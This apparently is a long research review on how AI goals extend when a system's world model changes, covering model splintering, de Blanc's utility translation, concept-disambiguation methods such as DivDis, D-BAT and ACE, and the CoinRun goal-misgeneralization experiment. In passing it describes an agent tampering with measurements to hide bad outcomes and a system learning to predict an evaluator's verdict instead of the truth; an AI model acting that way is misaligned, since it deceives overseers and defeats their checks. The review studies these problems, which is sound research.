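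Armstrong's formalism is stricter about splits than Dietrich's. If q merely discards shape, a red egg has to be worth as much as a red cube, so the reward can become ambiguous only in what economists would call an expansion. Value splintering therefore matches outcome refinement only if the old concept of a red object already covered red eggs without distinguishing them from red cubes. An engineer whose only labelled red objects were cubes could argue that it did or that it didn't, and in either case the economists' axioms don't determine what a red egg is worth.

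### Extending someone else's preferences

Economists can leave the value of a red egg open because the collector will decide it herself. Once she knows about shape, an observer can offer her a red egg or a blue cube and see which she takes. The observer can then use Karni and Vierø's axioms to check whether her choices before and after the discovery are consistent. An AI system that collects for an owner has to work out the later preferences itself, and they are supposed to match the owner's.

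The owner's present choices may be of little help. Suppose she distinguishes objects only by colour, while the AI also distinguishes them by shape. If the AI offers her a red cube or a red egg, she sees only two red objects, and her indifference is no evidence of what she would prefer if she could tell them apart. Or the AI might propose to deliver a red object if the next crate contains cubes and a blue one if it contains eggs. In Dietrich's model, she cannot represent this plan, because its outcome depends on a distinction she doesn't draw. The model makes no prediction about her choice unless the modeller assumes that she ignores the plan or misperceives it.

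The AI could explain shape to her. Economists have studied this kind of disclosure, so their work is not always about a single agent. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), a principal offers a menu of contracts, and another party can make the principal aware that costs might be higher than she had imagined. Because that party may have its own reasons for telling her, the paper applies reverse Bayesianism only to the possibilities she cannot rule out once she is aware of more. It also requires her to give at least some of the new possibilities a positive probability.

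The paper is relevant to AI systems because a system that explains new distinctions to its owner also chooses which ones to explain. But the principal still revises her own beliefs to pursue her own ends. The paper notes that work on games with unawareness implicitly assumes that growing awareness leaves each player's attitudes to risk unchanged. No player has to work out what another would value after learning a new concept.

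Designers can bring the AI's task closer to the economists' by treating the owner's wishes as an unknown fact. The AI's utility then depends on whether she gets what she wants, and its states include "she wants red objects" and "she wants cubes". If it considers these equally likely, a red cube has an expected value of 1, a red egg and a blue cube 0.5 each, and a blue egg 0. The owner can resolve the uncertainty by answering one question. If the AI later learns about metals and considers a third hypothesis, that she wants objects containing palladium, it can use reverse Bayesianism to keep the odds between the first two unchanged.

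This approach, which resembles inverse reward design, assumes that the owner already wants something definite. If she has never thought about shape and would form a preference only when asked, both original hypotheses are false. The AI then has to decide how to help her form the preference, or what to do without it.

*The blue-minimising robot and model splintering* outlines how an AI system might keep extending its goals once it can learn nothing more from human feedback. Until then, it uses a mixture of actual feedback and an idealised version of it. Afterwards it extends its goals automatically and somewhat conservatively, relying partly on its original algorithm and partly on what it has learned about extending goals. The essay suggests that designers may be able to program or train all this, since people manage it themselves, at least imperfectly. The economic theories of growing awareness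 have no counterpart to idealised feedback. They test whether an agent's new preferences are consistent with her old ones, but not whether she ought to have them.

### Cases the model could not express, ruled out or never saw labelled

Suppose a robot has been trained on labelled red cubes and blue eggs, and then meets its first red egg. Its old model might have had no concept of shape, so it couldn't represent "red egg". The model might have included shape but assigned red eggs a probability of zero. Or it might have assigned a probability of one in twenty to an object being a red egg, even though the training data contained no labelled red eggs.

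Schipper's test with prizes can distinguish these cases.

| Old model | Prize if the next object is a red egg | Prize if it is not | Is meeting one awareness growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not express it | No value | No value | Yes, if the robot gains the concept |
| Gave it probability zero | No value | As good as a certain prize | No |
| Gave it 0.05, saw no label | A 5% chance of the prize | A 95% chance of the prize | No |

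Only the robot that gains the concept of shape becomes more aware. A robot that expected red eggs but never saw one labelled lacks only information about their value. When it encounters one, its features stay the same, and its probabilities need not change either.

A robot that gave red eggs a probability of zero must revise its beliefs. Extended Bayesianism normally keeps zero probabilities at zero, but it imposes no constraint when the agent learns something it had considered impossible. Karni and Vierø's rule gives more guidance because it preserves the odds among the states that the robot already considered feasible.

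The reward is ambiguous in all three cases, because the labels fit both counting red objects and counting cubes. For the robot that expected red eggs, it was ambiguous before any appeared. A value can therefore splinter without awareness growing, as it does in Armstrong's main example. When the agent adds shape and glow to its model of rubes and bleggs, its awareness grows, but the reward does not splinter until a red furred cube appears. The first model, with only colour and texture, could already describe something red and furred, although its environments contained no such thing. Discovering one such cube among a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs can leave the odds of rube to blegg at exactly 1 to 1,000, so it does not violate reverse Bayesianism.

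Awareness growth and splintering coincide when the AI that sorts rubes from bleggs learns about the metals inside them. It can then distinguish rubes it could not tell apart before, and its reward does not determine whether they are worth the same.

The classification also depends on whose model is in question. If a supervisor tracks only colour while the AI also records texture, only the AI can express a red furred cube. Similarly, a happiness-maximizing system might meet cheerful humanoid robots. If it had no concept of a machine, it could not have expressed them, but if it had read about robots, it might have expected them and lacked only a label. Many image classifiers may also lack only labels, which affects how much of the economists' theory applies to them.

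On AXRP, Armstrong described a continuum from repainted cars to ontological crises, which orders cases by how obvious the right way to extend a concept is. How obvious it is need not depend on whether anyone foresaw the case. A car painted a colour nobody had imagined would obviously still be a car. A robot could also have expected red eggs for years without knowing whether to collect them.

Awareness still makes a practical difference for a system that has to prepare for such cases. A robot that expects red eggs can ask about them before it finds one. A robot that considers them impossible has no reason to ask, though its designers could give it a reason by making it assign a small probability to every combination it can describe. A robot without the concept of shape cannot formulate the question.

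## When the old concepts cannot be mapped onto the new model

Red objects were still red after the robot learned about shape, but other changes of model are more drastic. For centuries, European physicians held that health depended on a balance of four bodily fluids, or humours: blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. When their successors gave up this theory, they concluded that black bile did not exist, rather than dividing it into finer kinds or adding a fifth fluid. A reconceptualization is a change of concepts like this one, in which the new model neither refines nor extends the old one.

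Neither economists nor philosophers have a settled name or formal treatment for such changes, though several have described something close.

### Regrouping, replacing and withdrawing

An agent in Dietrich's theory can regroup the world in any way. She might sort objects first by colour and later only by shape, so that neither set of concepts refines the other. Dietrich speaks of an agent "reconceiving" her states and acts. In his opening example, an act has two possible outcomes under the old concepts but only one under the new ones. But his rules for revising utilities and probabilities constrain only the outcomes and events that survive the change. If none survive, the rules fix only the probabilities of things like coin tosses. His model also assumes that an observer can describe the old and new concepts as groupings of the same underlying possibilities.

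In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that growing awareness always replaces the agent's whole space of possibilities. A possibility in their model marks each of the agent's basic propositions as true or false, so adding one proposition changes every possibility. The agent keeps all the old propositions, though they may relate to one another differently.

One of Steele and Stefánsson's examples is special relativity. Nineteenth-century physicists could already ask whether the measured speed of light would always be 300,000 kilometres per second, however fast the observer was moving. When they became aware of Einstein's theory and accepted it, they changed their relative confidence in the possible answers, contrary to reverse Bayesianism. A defender of reverse Bayesianism could reply that the theory gave the old sentence a new meaning, so the physicists were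 no longer considering the same proposition. Steele and Stefánsson find this reply ad hoc. They seem right about the speed of light, but the reply is more plausible for a term like "mass", whose role in physics changed.

In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) plans to explain how agents form and withdraw attitudes, as well as how they change them. What the physicians did is closer to withdrawing an attitude than to lowering a probability, but someone can withdraw an opinion and keep the concept. The published book's rule for growing awareness, which Steele and Stefánsson quote, is in effect reverse Bayesianism, so it also depends on the old concepts.

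De Canson holds that every proposition an agent entertained before her awareness grew persists afterwards, which leaves no room for reconceptualization. On her view, "this patient has too much black bile" would still be a meaningful claim after physicians abandoned the humours, but they would give it a probability of zero. She mentions a harder case, in which someone thinks a book could be by bell hooks or by Gloria Jean Watkins, not knowing that they are the same person. When he finds out, two of his possibilities become one, whereas a refinement can only divide possibilities. De Canson could treat this discovery, too, as a change of belief, in which the probability of "by hooks but not by Watkins" falls to zero.

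### Mass, honour and black bile

Armstrong's map q must relate every environment in the old model to at least one in the new model. Such a map is easiest to find for his example of total rest mass, where the model changes from Newtonian mechanics to special relativity.

In Newtonian mechanics, a system's mass is the sum of the masses of its parts, and it stays the same as long as nothing enters or leaves. In relativity, a system's rest mass still has the second property but not the first. When an electron meets its antiparticle, a positron, both can vanish and leave two photons, which have no rest mass. The sum of the parts' rest masses falls to zero, but the system's rest mass, which includes the energy of its parts, does not change. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep the total mass in a sealed box constant, and this reaction happens inside the box. The agent has failed if "total mass" means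 the sum of the parts' rest masses, but has succeeded if it means the rest mass of the system.

In everyday conditions the two measures almost agree. Burning enough hydrogen to make a kilogram of water releases about 16 million joules and reduces the molecules' rest mass by less than a fifth of a microgram. A Newtonian history in which the masses before and after are exactly equal therefore has a counterpart in relativity only if we round the masses, for example to the nearest milligram. So q exists approximately for slow objects and ordinary chemistry. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that Newton's mass and Einstein's are different concepts even at low speeds, where physicists can measure them in the same way. That may be true, but q only has to match their values.

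For honour, q can be exact in some cases and undefined in others. Imagine a small society in which everyone with a good reputation also keeps promises and avenges insults, and everyone else does neither. A modern observer who treats these as three separate features can map the first group to "honoured" and the second to "dishonoured". But q has no obvious value for an honest man whom a rival has slandered. Armstrong's definition allows this gap, but q may cover few cases, and those may vary from place to place. Armstrong notes that even strong honour cultures disagreed about what honour was.

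Splitting a value like this can also be useful. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) extends decision theory to agents who refine their values as well as their beliefs, and shows that zero-sum games typically become positive-sum when both players refine their values. For example, two rivals for a single prize called honour have directly opposed interests, but if one discovers that he wants reputation and the other that he wants integrity, both can succeed. But this theory also treats the change as refinement, so it does not cover the loss of a concept.

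Black bile is one concept lost in this way. Suppose a physician had programmed a machine to keep patients' humours in balance, and the machine then learned modern medicine. No environment in its new model contains black bile, so the old environments have no counterparts and q fails. Armstrong lets a model exclude environments where it does not work, but in humoral medicine every patient has some black bile, so excluding the environments that contain it would leave none. Modern medicine is therefore not a refinement of humoral medicine in Armstrong's sense. Both of his definitions of splintering apply only to refinements, so neither covers the machine's goal, although his informal account clearly does. His later category of models does not help, because it requires every old environment with positive probability to be linked to something in the new model.

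The machine could build a map by predicting what a humoral physician would have diagnosed. Patients he would have called melancholic would then count as having too much black bile. This gives every old diagnosis a counterpart, but it changes the machine's goal to making patients look balanced to a physician whose theory it has rejected as false.

Treating the discovery as a change of belief, as de Canson's view suggests, keeps the goal meaningful but makes it useless. If balanced humours have a utility of 1 and anything else has 0, a machine that is certain there are no humours to balance gives every action an expected utility of 0, so it has no reason to prefer curing a patient to poisoning one. To do better, it would have to consider why the physician cared about the humours, presumably to keep people well. Neither the old utility function nor the new medical theory contains that information.

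### De Blanc's translation between models

Nine years before Armstrong defined splintering, Peter de Blanc proposed a way to carry a utility function from an old model into a new one when nobody has supplied a map between them (*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, 2011). In one of his examples, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model that may not refer to atoms.

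He works with finite-state models. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a hidden state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the new state. The old and new models must have the same possible actions and readings, but their hidden states can differ.

The method looks for a translation φ that gives, for each new state, a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities. De Blanc also uses a translation in the other direction, which he calls φ⁻¹. It need not be a true inverse, so ψ is a clearer name. The translations should let each model simulate the other. For example, to predict the result of an action in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model, predict the result there, and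 translate the result back. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

Write T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ for the tables of probabilities with which action x leads from one state to another in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ for the tables of sensor readings. The method chooses φ and ψ to minimize

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over states. It is zero if the simulated probabilities match the model's own, and grows as the simulation gives less probability to what the model predicts. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra translation in both sensor terms, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible in his own example. This version follows his explanation.)

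In the example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started with random translations and repeatedly adjusted them to reduce the total. It got stuck at several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave the translation below. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, standing on the second square of the old four-square corridor.

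| New square | Old square | Utility for the right end | Utility for old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as de Blanc expected. The method also gives a sensible answer for the other goal, with partial credit for the middle square. The method uses no labels for the squares and derives the correspondence from how the two models behave.

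The example is easy, though, because the agent can see when it is at the right end. The translation is less accurate in the middle. Suppose the agent is on new square 2 and moves right, to new square 3. To simulate this in the old model, it translates its position to old square 2, moves to old square 3 and translates back. The result is new square 4 with probability 0.715 and new square 3, the correct answer, with probability 0.283. When new square 3 is translated to the old model and back, it comes back as itself only 28 per cent of the time, although De Blanc observes that such a round trip nearly recovers the original state.

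He calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, or when the models are continuous or use time steps of different sizes. As an alternative, he suggests giving the agent a single model with utilities for only some of its states and having the agent generalize to the rest. This is close to what Armstrong later called value extrapolation.

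Armstrong's red furred cube shows a limit that de Blanc does not discuss. Suppose the old model has two states, a rube that always looks red and smooth and a blegg that always looks blue and furred. The new model adds an object that always looks red and furred. This reading has probability zero under every mixture of the old states, so the divergence is infinite for every φ and the method cannot choose between translations. The programmers could avoid this by giving every reading a small probability in both old states, say one in a thousand. But if "red and furred" had the same probability in both, it would not help to choose between them, and the choice would depend on how the object responded to the agent's actions.

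A more basic problem is that the method chooses φ to preserve predictions, without considering what made the old states valuable. In a model of an honour culture, an insult takes a man's honour away and revenge restores it. Reputation behaves like this but integrity does not, so the method would translate honour as reputation. That translation would lose what mattered to people who admired honourable men for keeping their word. φ must also assign every new state to some mixture of old ones, so it cannot mark a state as having no counterpart. An engineer could treat a large remaining divergence as a warning, but could not learn from it what the agent should value instead.

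### Is an approximate map enough?

The economic theory has a similar gap. Karni and Vierø's rules apply only if the old states survive in some form, and Dietrich's rules leave almost everything open when no old concept survives. So in practice, neither set of rules gives an agent a way to carry its goal over to the new model, and neither does Armstrong's definition.

A defender of either theory could answer that agents don't need exact maps between whole theories. Armstrong argues that a task doesn't need a definition that works in every possible universe, and that reasonable extensions to the situations an agent meets may be enough. Engineers, for example, still design bridges with Newtonian mass. On this view, an agent can use an approximate q where the old concept worked well, and become cautious or ask for help elsewhere.

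This is a good answer for mass, because the agent can use relativity to calculate how large the error is and when the old concept stops being reliable. For an airliner in flight, the energy of motion adds less than one part in a trillion to its mass. The agent has no comparable measure of error for honour, because an action that increases reputation at the expense of integrity is a mistake only if integrity was what mattered. The concept of black bile was not approximately right in any range of cases, although some of the treatments based on it may have worked for other reasons.

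Even for mass, an approximate map is safe only if the agent's options stay within the range where the map is accurate, and pursuing the goal can take the agent outside that range. Suppose engineers who know only Newtonian physics tell a system to reduce the total mass of the waste in a sealed drum. They expect it to report that this is impossible without opening the drum. A system that knows relativity could look for a way to turn the waste into radiation inside the drum. If the drum contained the radiation, the sum of the particles' rest masses would fall, but the drum would weigh the same as before.

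## Algorithms that learn several concepts from the same labels

Machine-learning researchers have been working on a small version of what Armstrong considers the harder half of the problem, getting the right meaning onto the list of candidates. Here, the labels on a set of pictures or sentences fit two concepts equally well, and the system has to learn both. Both concepts still apply to the new data, so the change is less drastic than the loss of black bile.

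### Why labels alone are not enough

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a classifier learning to tell cows from camels. In its training pictures, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. As with the wolves on snow and the foxes on grass, the classifier could go by the animal or by the background. In a complete spurious correlation like this one, two features always coincide in the training data, so nobody can tell from the labels which one matters. Researchers call the unwanted feature, here the background, spurious.

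When two features are imperfectly correlated, the exceptions are evidence of which feature the labels refer to. Waterbirds, a standard dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, has 4,795 training pictures, and 240 of them show a land bird on water or a water bird on land. Several methods give such exceptions extra weight in training, which is impossible if the training data has none.

Collecting more pictures of the same kind doesn't help either. Lee and colleagues consider all classifiers whose expected error on the training distribution is at most a small number ε. Any two of them give almost the same answers on data from that distribution, including data held back for testing, so a good test score is no reason to prefer one to another. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a similar result for methods that compare several training environments, such as photographs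 from different farms. If the relation between background and animal is the same on every farm, the intended feature can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. A few diverse farms can be more informative than many similar ones if the relation varies in enough different ways.

Neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that predicts the labels, and green is easier to detect than a cow, so training several networks from different random starting points tends to produce several classifiers that detect the background. The same bias can do harm in medicine. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect drains and do worse on patients still awaiting treatment.

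### Goals that coincide in training

Goals can be ambiguous in the same way. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies how developers could train an AI system to answer questions honestly, including questions whose answers the developers can't check. The paper describes the environment as a graph of variables that influence one another, including the agent's decisions and utility. A distribution is one way of setting the probabilities in this graph. An agent has a policy for every distribution, but the developers can train it only on a limited set of distributions, S.

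They define a training environment as ambiguous between two utility functions, U and Ũ, if U and Ũ have the same set of optimal policies in every distribution in S. Suppose U rewards naming the animal in a picture and Ũ rewards naming the animal that usually goes with the background. If S contains only cows on grass and camels on sand, the optimal policies for both are all those that name these animals correctly, whatever they would answer for other pictures. Adding one distribution with cows on sand would end the ambiguity.

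Ũ substantially diverges from U if, in some distribution, every policy that is best for Ũ does much worse on U than the best policy for U. The main lemma has two conditions:

1. The training strategy may output any agent that is optimal for U throughout S.
2. The environment is ambiguous on S between U and a substantially divergent Ũ.

The strategy may then output an agent that misgeneralizes, competently pursuing Ũ outside S. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ in every distribution. This agent is also optimal for U throughout S because of the ambiguity, so the strategy may output it. But it does badly on U in some distribution outside S because of the divergence.

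Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to an engineer who labels code as correct or incorrect and makes no mistakes in training. A system could learn to predict whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Both predictions earn full reward in training, but they differ when the code has a bug too subtle for her to notice. Even perfect feedback in training therefore can't guarantee an honest system if the evaluator would make mistakes outside training.

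Much of the argument depends on the first condition, which Friedl and colleagues call indifference. It means that, as far as the developers know, training could produce either agent. The lemma gives no probability for the bad outcome, and a bias towards simple rules could make that outcome very likely or very unlikely. The result also covers only strategies that depend on the agent's behaviour, so developers who can inspect its internal workings may be able to do better.

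They also assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. This excludes cases like the humours, where a question has no counterpart in the agent's model. So goals can be impossible to tell apart in training even when the developers and the agent share all their concepts.

### Finding the candidates and choosing one

Lee and colleagues divide the task into two stages. In the first, diversification, they train several classifiers that all fit the labels but disagree on new, unlabelled pictures. In the second, disambiguation, they use a little extra information to choose one.

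The first stage needs new pictures on which the concepts give different answers, such as a cow on sand or a camel on grass. Lee and colleagues treat two classifiers as the same if they give the same answers on every unlabelled picture, so without any such pictures the animal classifier and the background classifier count as one. The system that confused happy humans with cheerful robots would need footage of cheerful robots, though nobody would have to label it. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) calls the share of new data on which the concepts disagree the mix rate. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) proposed an earlier method that doesn't need unlabelled data for this stage, because it penalizes classifiers for responding in similar ways to small changes in the training inputs.

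For the second stage, Lee and colleagues usually ask for labels on the pictures where the classifiers disagree most. A single label for a cow on sand can be enough. Labelling random pictures is less efficient because, if the mix rate is 0.1, only one picture in ten distinguishes the two concepts, so it takes ten labels on average to get a useful one. With sixteen random labels, the number of labels they normally use, there is still a 19 per cent chance that none is useful.

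A person can also choose between classifiers without labelling any new data. Lee and colleagues trained two classifiers on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, with the digit and the vehicle always matching. Heat maps of the regions that influenced each classifier showed that one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Anyone who knew that the vehicle mattered could choose correctly after seeing the maps for one training picture. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) combines a set of reward models instead of choosing one, giving more weight to those that fit a few labelled examples, without retraining any of them.

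Both ways of choosing are consistent with the impossibility result. A labelled cow on sand adds a distribution in which the two goals have different optimal policies, and a heat map adds information that isn't about behaviour. The engineer's choice is harder because her two candidates disagree on exactly the code that fools her. Her label would favour the wrong one, so she would need an independent check, such as running the program.

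Developers can sometimes choose between the learned concepts because they know how the concepts are related. Daniels and colleagues apply their method to an AI agent that may tamper with measurements to hide a bad outcome. They assume that it never tampers when the outcome is good. So when two classifiers disagree about whether an outcome was good, the one that predicts it was bad must be correct.

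### Three ways to produce disagreement

The method of Lee and colleagues, DivDis, uses one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which acts as a classifier. Training minimizes

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ D(p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ)) + λ₂ Σᵢ D(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)).

Here fᵢ is head i, ŷᵢ is its answer on a new picture, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that de Blanc also used. The first term is each head's error on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between each pair of heads, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's and is zero when the answers are statistically independent. The third term compares p(y), the designers' estimate of how common each answer should be, with how often a head gives each answer. This keeps the head from giving the same answer to every new picture. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the last two terms.

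Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximum disagreement because two heads that always give opposite answers disagree completely but rely on the same feature. Independence rules out such a pair, but it doesn't rule out a head that is undecided about every new picture. If a head can tell the new pictures from the old and gives every new one a 50 per cent chance of showing a cow, it is independent of every other head. It also satisfies the third term if the designers expect equal numbers of cows and camels.

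Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, went for maximum disagreement. Their method, D-BAT, first trains one model in the ordinary way. It then trains a second model, h₂, to minimize

(1/N) [Σ L(h₂(x), y) + α Σ A(x̃)],

where A(x̃) = −log(p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)).

The first sum is the second model's error on the N labelled examples, and the second sum runs over the new examples x̃. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models would disagree if each drew its answer independently from its own probabilities. The penalty A is therefore small when the models confidently disagree and very large when they confidently agree, and α sets the penalty's weight.

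D-BAT is designed for the worst case, since nobody knows the right labels for the new data. Pagliardini and colleagues look for a second model that fits the old labels as well as the first but disagrees with it as much as possible on the new data. They prove that this works in an idealized case in which colour and shape always match in the labelled data, the first model uses only colour, and the new data contain only objects whose colour and shape conflict (a mix rate of one). Disagreeing with the first model on these objects means classifying them by shape, so the second model learns shape.

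Real pictures contain more than two features. For example, if the new pictures came from a different camera, the second model could recognize them by their image quality and reverse the first model's answers on them without learning anything about shape. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that a bad choice of new data can introduce a shortcut like this.

ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, requires disagreement on only some of the new data. The user sets a lower bound on the mix rate. With two heads, and with 0 for "camel" and 1 for "cow", ACE repeats three steps:

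1. For each new picture, multiply the probability that head 1 gives to "camel" by the probability that head 2 gives to "cow". Then do the same with the answers swapped.
2. For each of these two patterns, select the k pictures with the highest products. By default, k is half the lower bound times the number of new pictures.
3. Adjust both heads to be more confident in these opposite answers on the selected pictures, while still fitting the labelled data.

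The full objective for two heads is the sum of

- the average of ℓ(y | x, θ₁) + ℓ(y | x, θ₂) over the labelled data,
- λ₀₁ times the average of ℓ(0 | x, θ₁) + ℓ(1 | x, θ₂) over the k pictures selected for the first pattern, and
- λ₁₀ times the average of ℓ(1 | x, θ₁) + ℓ(0 | x, θ₂) over the k pictures selected for the second.

Here ℓ(y | x, θ) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the head with parameters θ assigns to answer y, and the λs are weights. With more heads, the objective has a term for every pattern of answers in which at least two heads differ. There are six such patterns for three heads and fourteen for four.

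ACE amplifies existing differences between the heads. Two heads with different random starting points disagree slightly about a few pictures, and training first makes them more confident about those pictures. The lower bound rises gradually from zero to its chosen value during training, so the heads don't have to disagree about many pictures at the start.

Unlike DivDis, ACE discourages uncertain predictions, at least on the selected pictures. Daniels and colleagues expect this to push the boundary between "cow" and "camel" into regions where few pictures lie. They assume that human concepts also have boundaries in such regions, citing the hypothesis that learning systems converge on natural concepts. If that hypothesis is wrong for some concept, training for confident disagreement could just as easily produce two clear-cut concepts that no human uses.

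### A thousand new pictures

Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled pictures, half showing cows and half with grass in the background, and the mix rate is 0.1. The true pair is the two classifiers we want, one for the animal and one for the background. These two classifiers agree on 900 pictures.

| Picture | Number | Animal classifier | Background classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 450 | Cow | Cow |
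| Camel on sand | 450 | Camel | Camel |
| Cow on sand | 50 | Cow | Camel |
| Camel on grass | 50 | Camel | Cow |

If the two classifiers were independent, each of the four combinations would have 250 pictures. The mutual information of the true pair is

0.9 log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits,

or about 0.37 in the natural logarithms that Lee and colleagues use in their code. DivDis therefore penalizes the true pair. To avoid the penalty, two confident and balanced heads would have to disagree on 500 pictures, and at least 400 of those disagreements would be false.

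D-BAT penalizes all 900 agreements. If both models are 99 per cent confident in each answer, the penalty A is about 3.9 for a picture on which they agree and 0.02 for one on which they disagree. The total is about 3,532, of which the 100 disagreements contribute 2.

With a lower bound of 0.1, ACE selects 50 pictures for each pattern. For the true pair, these are the 50 cows on sand and the 50 camels on grass, and the penalty is zero if the heads are certain of their answers. With a bound of 0.5, ACE selects 250 pictures for each pattern, but only 50 of them are genuine disagreements, so it forces 200 false ones for each pattern, or 400 in all.

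| Method | Disagreements needed to avoid a penalty | False disagreements forced |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 500 | 400 |
| D-BAT | 1,000 | 900 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | At least 100 | 0 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | At least 500 | 400 |

DivDis does as badly here as ACE with a bound of 0.5, but the two differ at high mix rates. If the concepts disagreed on every picture, ACE would not penalize the true pair under either bound. DivDis would penalize it by a full bit, because each classifier's answer would determine the other's.

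These figures leave out the labelled data, which also influence what the heads learn. A cow on grass in the new set looks much like the cows on grass in the training set, so a head that fits the labels will tend to recognize it, whatever the penalty. Both Lee and colleagues and Pagliardini and colleagues can also give their penalties less weight. The example shows where each penalty pushes the heads, but how far they move also depends on the network and the pictures.

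ACE can make small errors even with the right lower bound. Daniels and colleagues process the new data in batches of 64 in most of their experiments. With a bound of 0.1, ACE then selects three pictures per batch for each pattern. A random batch contains 3.2 cows on sand on average, but more than a third of batches contain fewer than three, and in those ACE forces at least one false disagreement. Setting the bound somewhat below the expected mix rate therefore seems safer.

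One pattern may also be more common than the other. Daniels and colleagues use a set of celebrity portraits in which the concepts are hair colour and gender, and one pattern makes up 98 per cent of the disagreements. With 100 disagreements in 1,000 pictures, the split would be 98 to 2. Selecting 50 pictures for each pattern would then produce 48 false disagreements for the rarer one. For such data, Daniels and colleagues use a variant that selects the 100 most likely disagreements, regardless of pattern.

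### When the true concepts minimize the loss

Daniels and colleagues turn this comparison into a general claim about proper scoring. A loss is proper if the true concepts achieve its lowest possible value, so that no other pair can do better. For two concepts, they prove the following:

- DivDis is proper only if the mix rate equals the rate at which two independent concepts would disagree.
- D-BAT is proper only if the mix rate is one.
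- ACE is proper only if the lower bound for each pattern is no higher than that pattern's true rate.

The rate for DivDis is 0.5 when each concept applies to half of the new data. If each applied to only 10 per cent of the pictures, independent concepts would disagree on 18 per cent of them (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) had already found that neither DivDis nor D-BAT was best for every set of unlabelled data.

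Daniels and colleagues point out that being proper is a weak requirement. Ordinary training is trivially proper because it has no penalty on new data, so the true pair does as well as any other pair that fits the labels. ACE with a low bound has some of the same weakness. Two heads that disagreed confidently about 100 blurred pictures, 50 in each direction, would also have a penalty of zero, even if blur had nothing to do with cows or grass. Daniels and colleagues list this as a basic limitation of their method. Raising the bound rules out more of these accidental pairs, but a bound above the true mix rate also rules out the true pair.

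### Estimating the mix rate

Users may know roughly how often the concepts disagree. If they don't, Daniels and colleagues suggest training ACE with a range of lower bounds and comparing the losses on data held back from training. This loss is an average over the selected pictures, so it should stay about the same until the bound exceeds the true mix rate and ACE begins to select pictures on which the concepts agree. The user then picks the highest bound that doesn't substantially increase the loss.

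In the example with 1,000 pictures, suppose the true pair is 99 per cent confident in each answer. With a bound of 0.05 or 0.1, the new-data loss, which adds the two patterns with equal weights, is about 0.04. With a bound of 0.2, the concepts agree on half of the selected pictures, and the loss rises to about 4.6. The actual increase would be smaller, because heads trained with the higher bound would learn to disagree about more pictures. Using held-back pictures helps, because disagreements that the heads have memorized don't carry over to those pictures.

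The signal was very strong for artificial pictures and moderately strong for more realistic ones. Daniels and colleagues still had to set a threshold for how much the loss could increase. They admit that they chose it ad hoc, using the true mix rates and the test results, which a real user wouldn't have. The method also requires many training runs. It could overestimate the mix rate if the heads learned to disagree about an irrelevant feature, such as blur, because that disagreement would carry over to the held-back pictures and keep the loss low.

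## What the experiments delivered

Aligned AI announced ACE in 2023 as a way to teach an agent to play the video game CoinRun, two years before Daniels and colleagues published a version that classifies pictures and sentences. In CoinRun, a small figure runs and jumps past monsters and other hazards to reach a coin. OpenAI researchers built the game in 2018 to test whether agents could handle levels they had never seen. Another group later used it to show that an agent could handle new levels well and still pursue the wrong goal.

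### An agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels with a coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, it still avoided the hazards but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right was apparently easier to learn than getting the coin.

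The agent's actor, which chose the moves, and its critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come, had even learned different wrong goals. On 950 images from various stages of the levels, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The critic seemed to assign high value to being next to the end wall. Langosco and colleagues then made that wall permeable. An actor following the critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall or turned back to it, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

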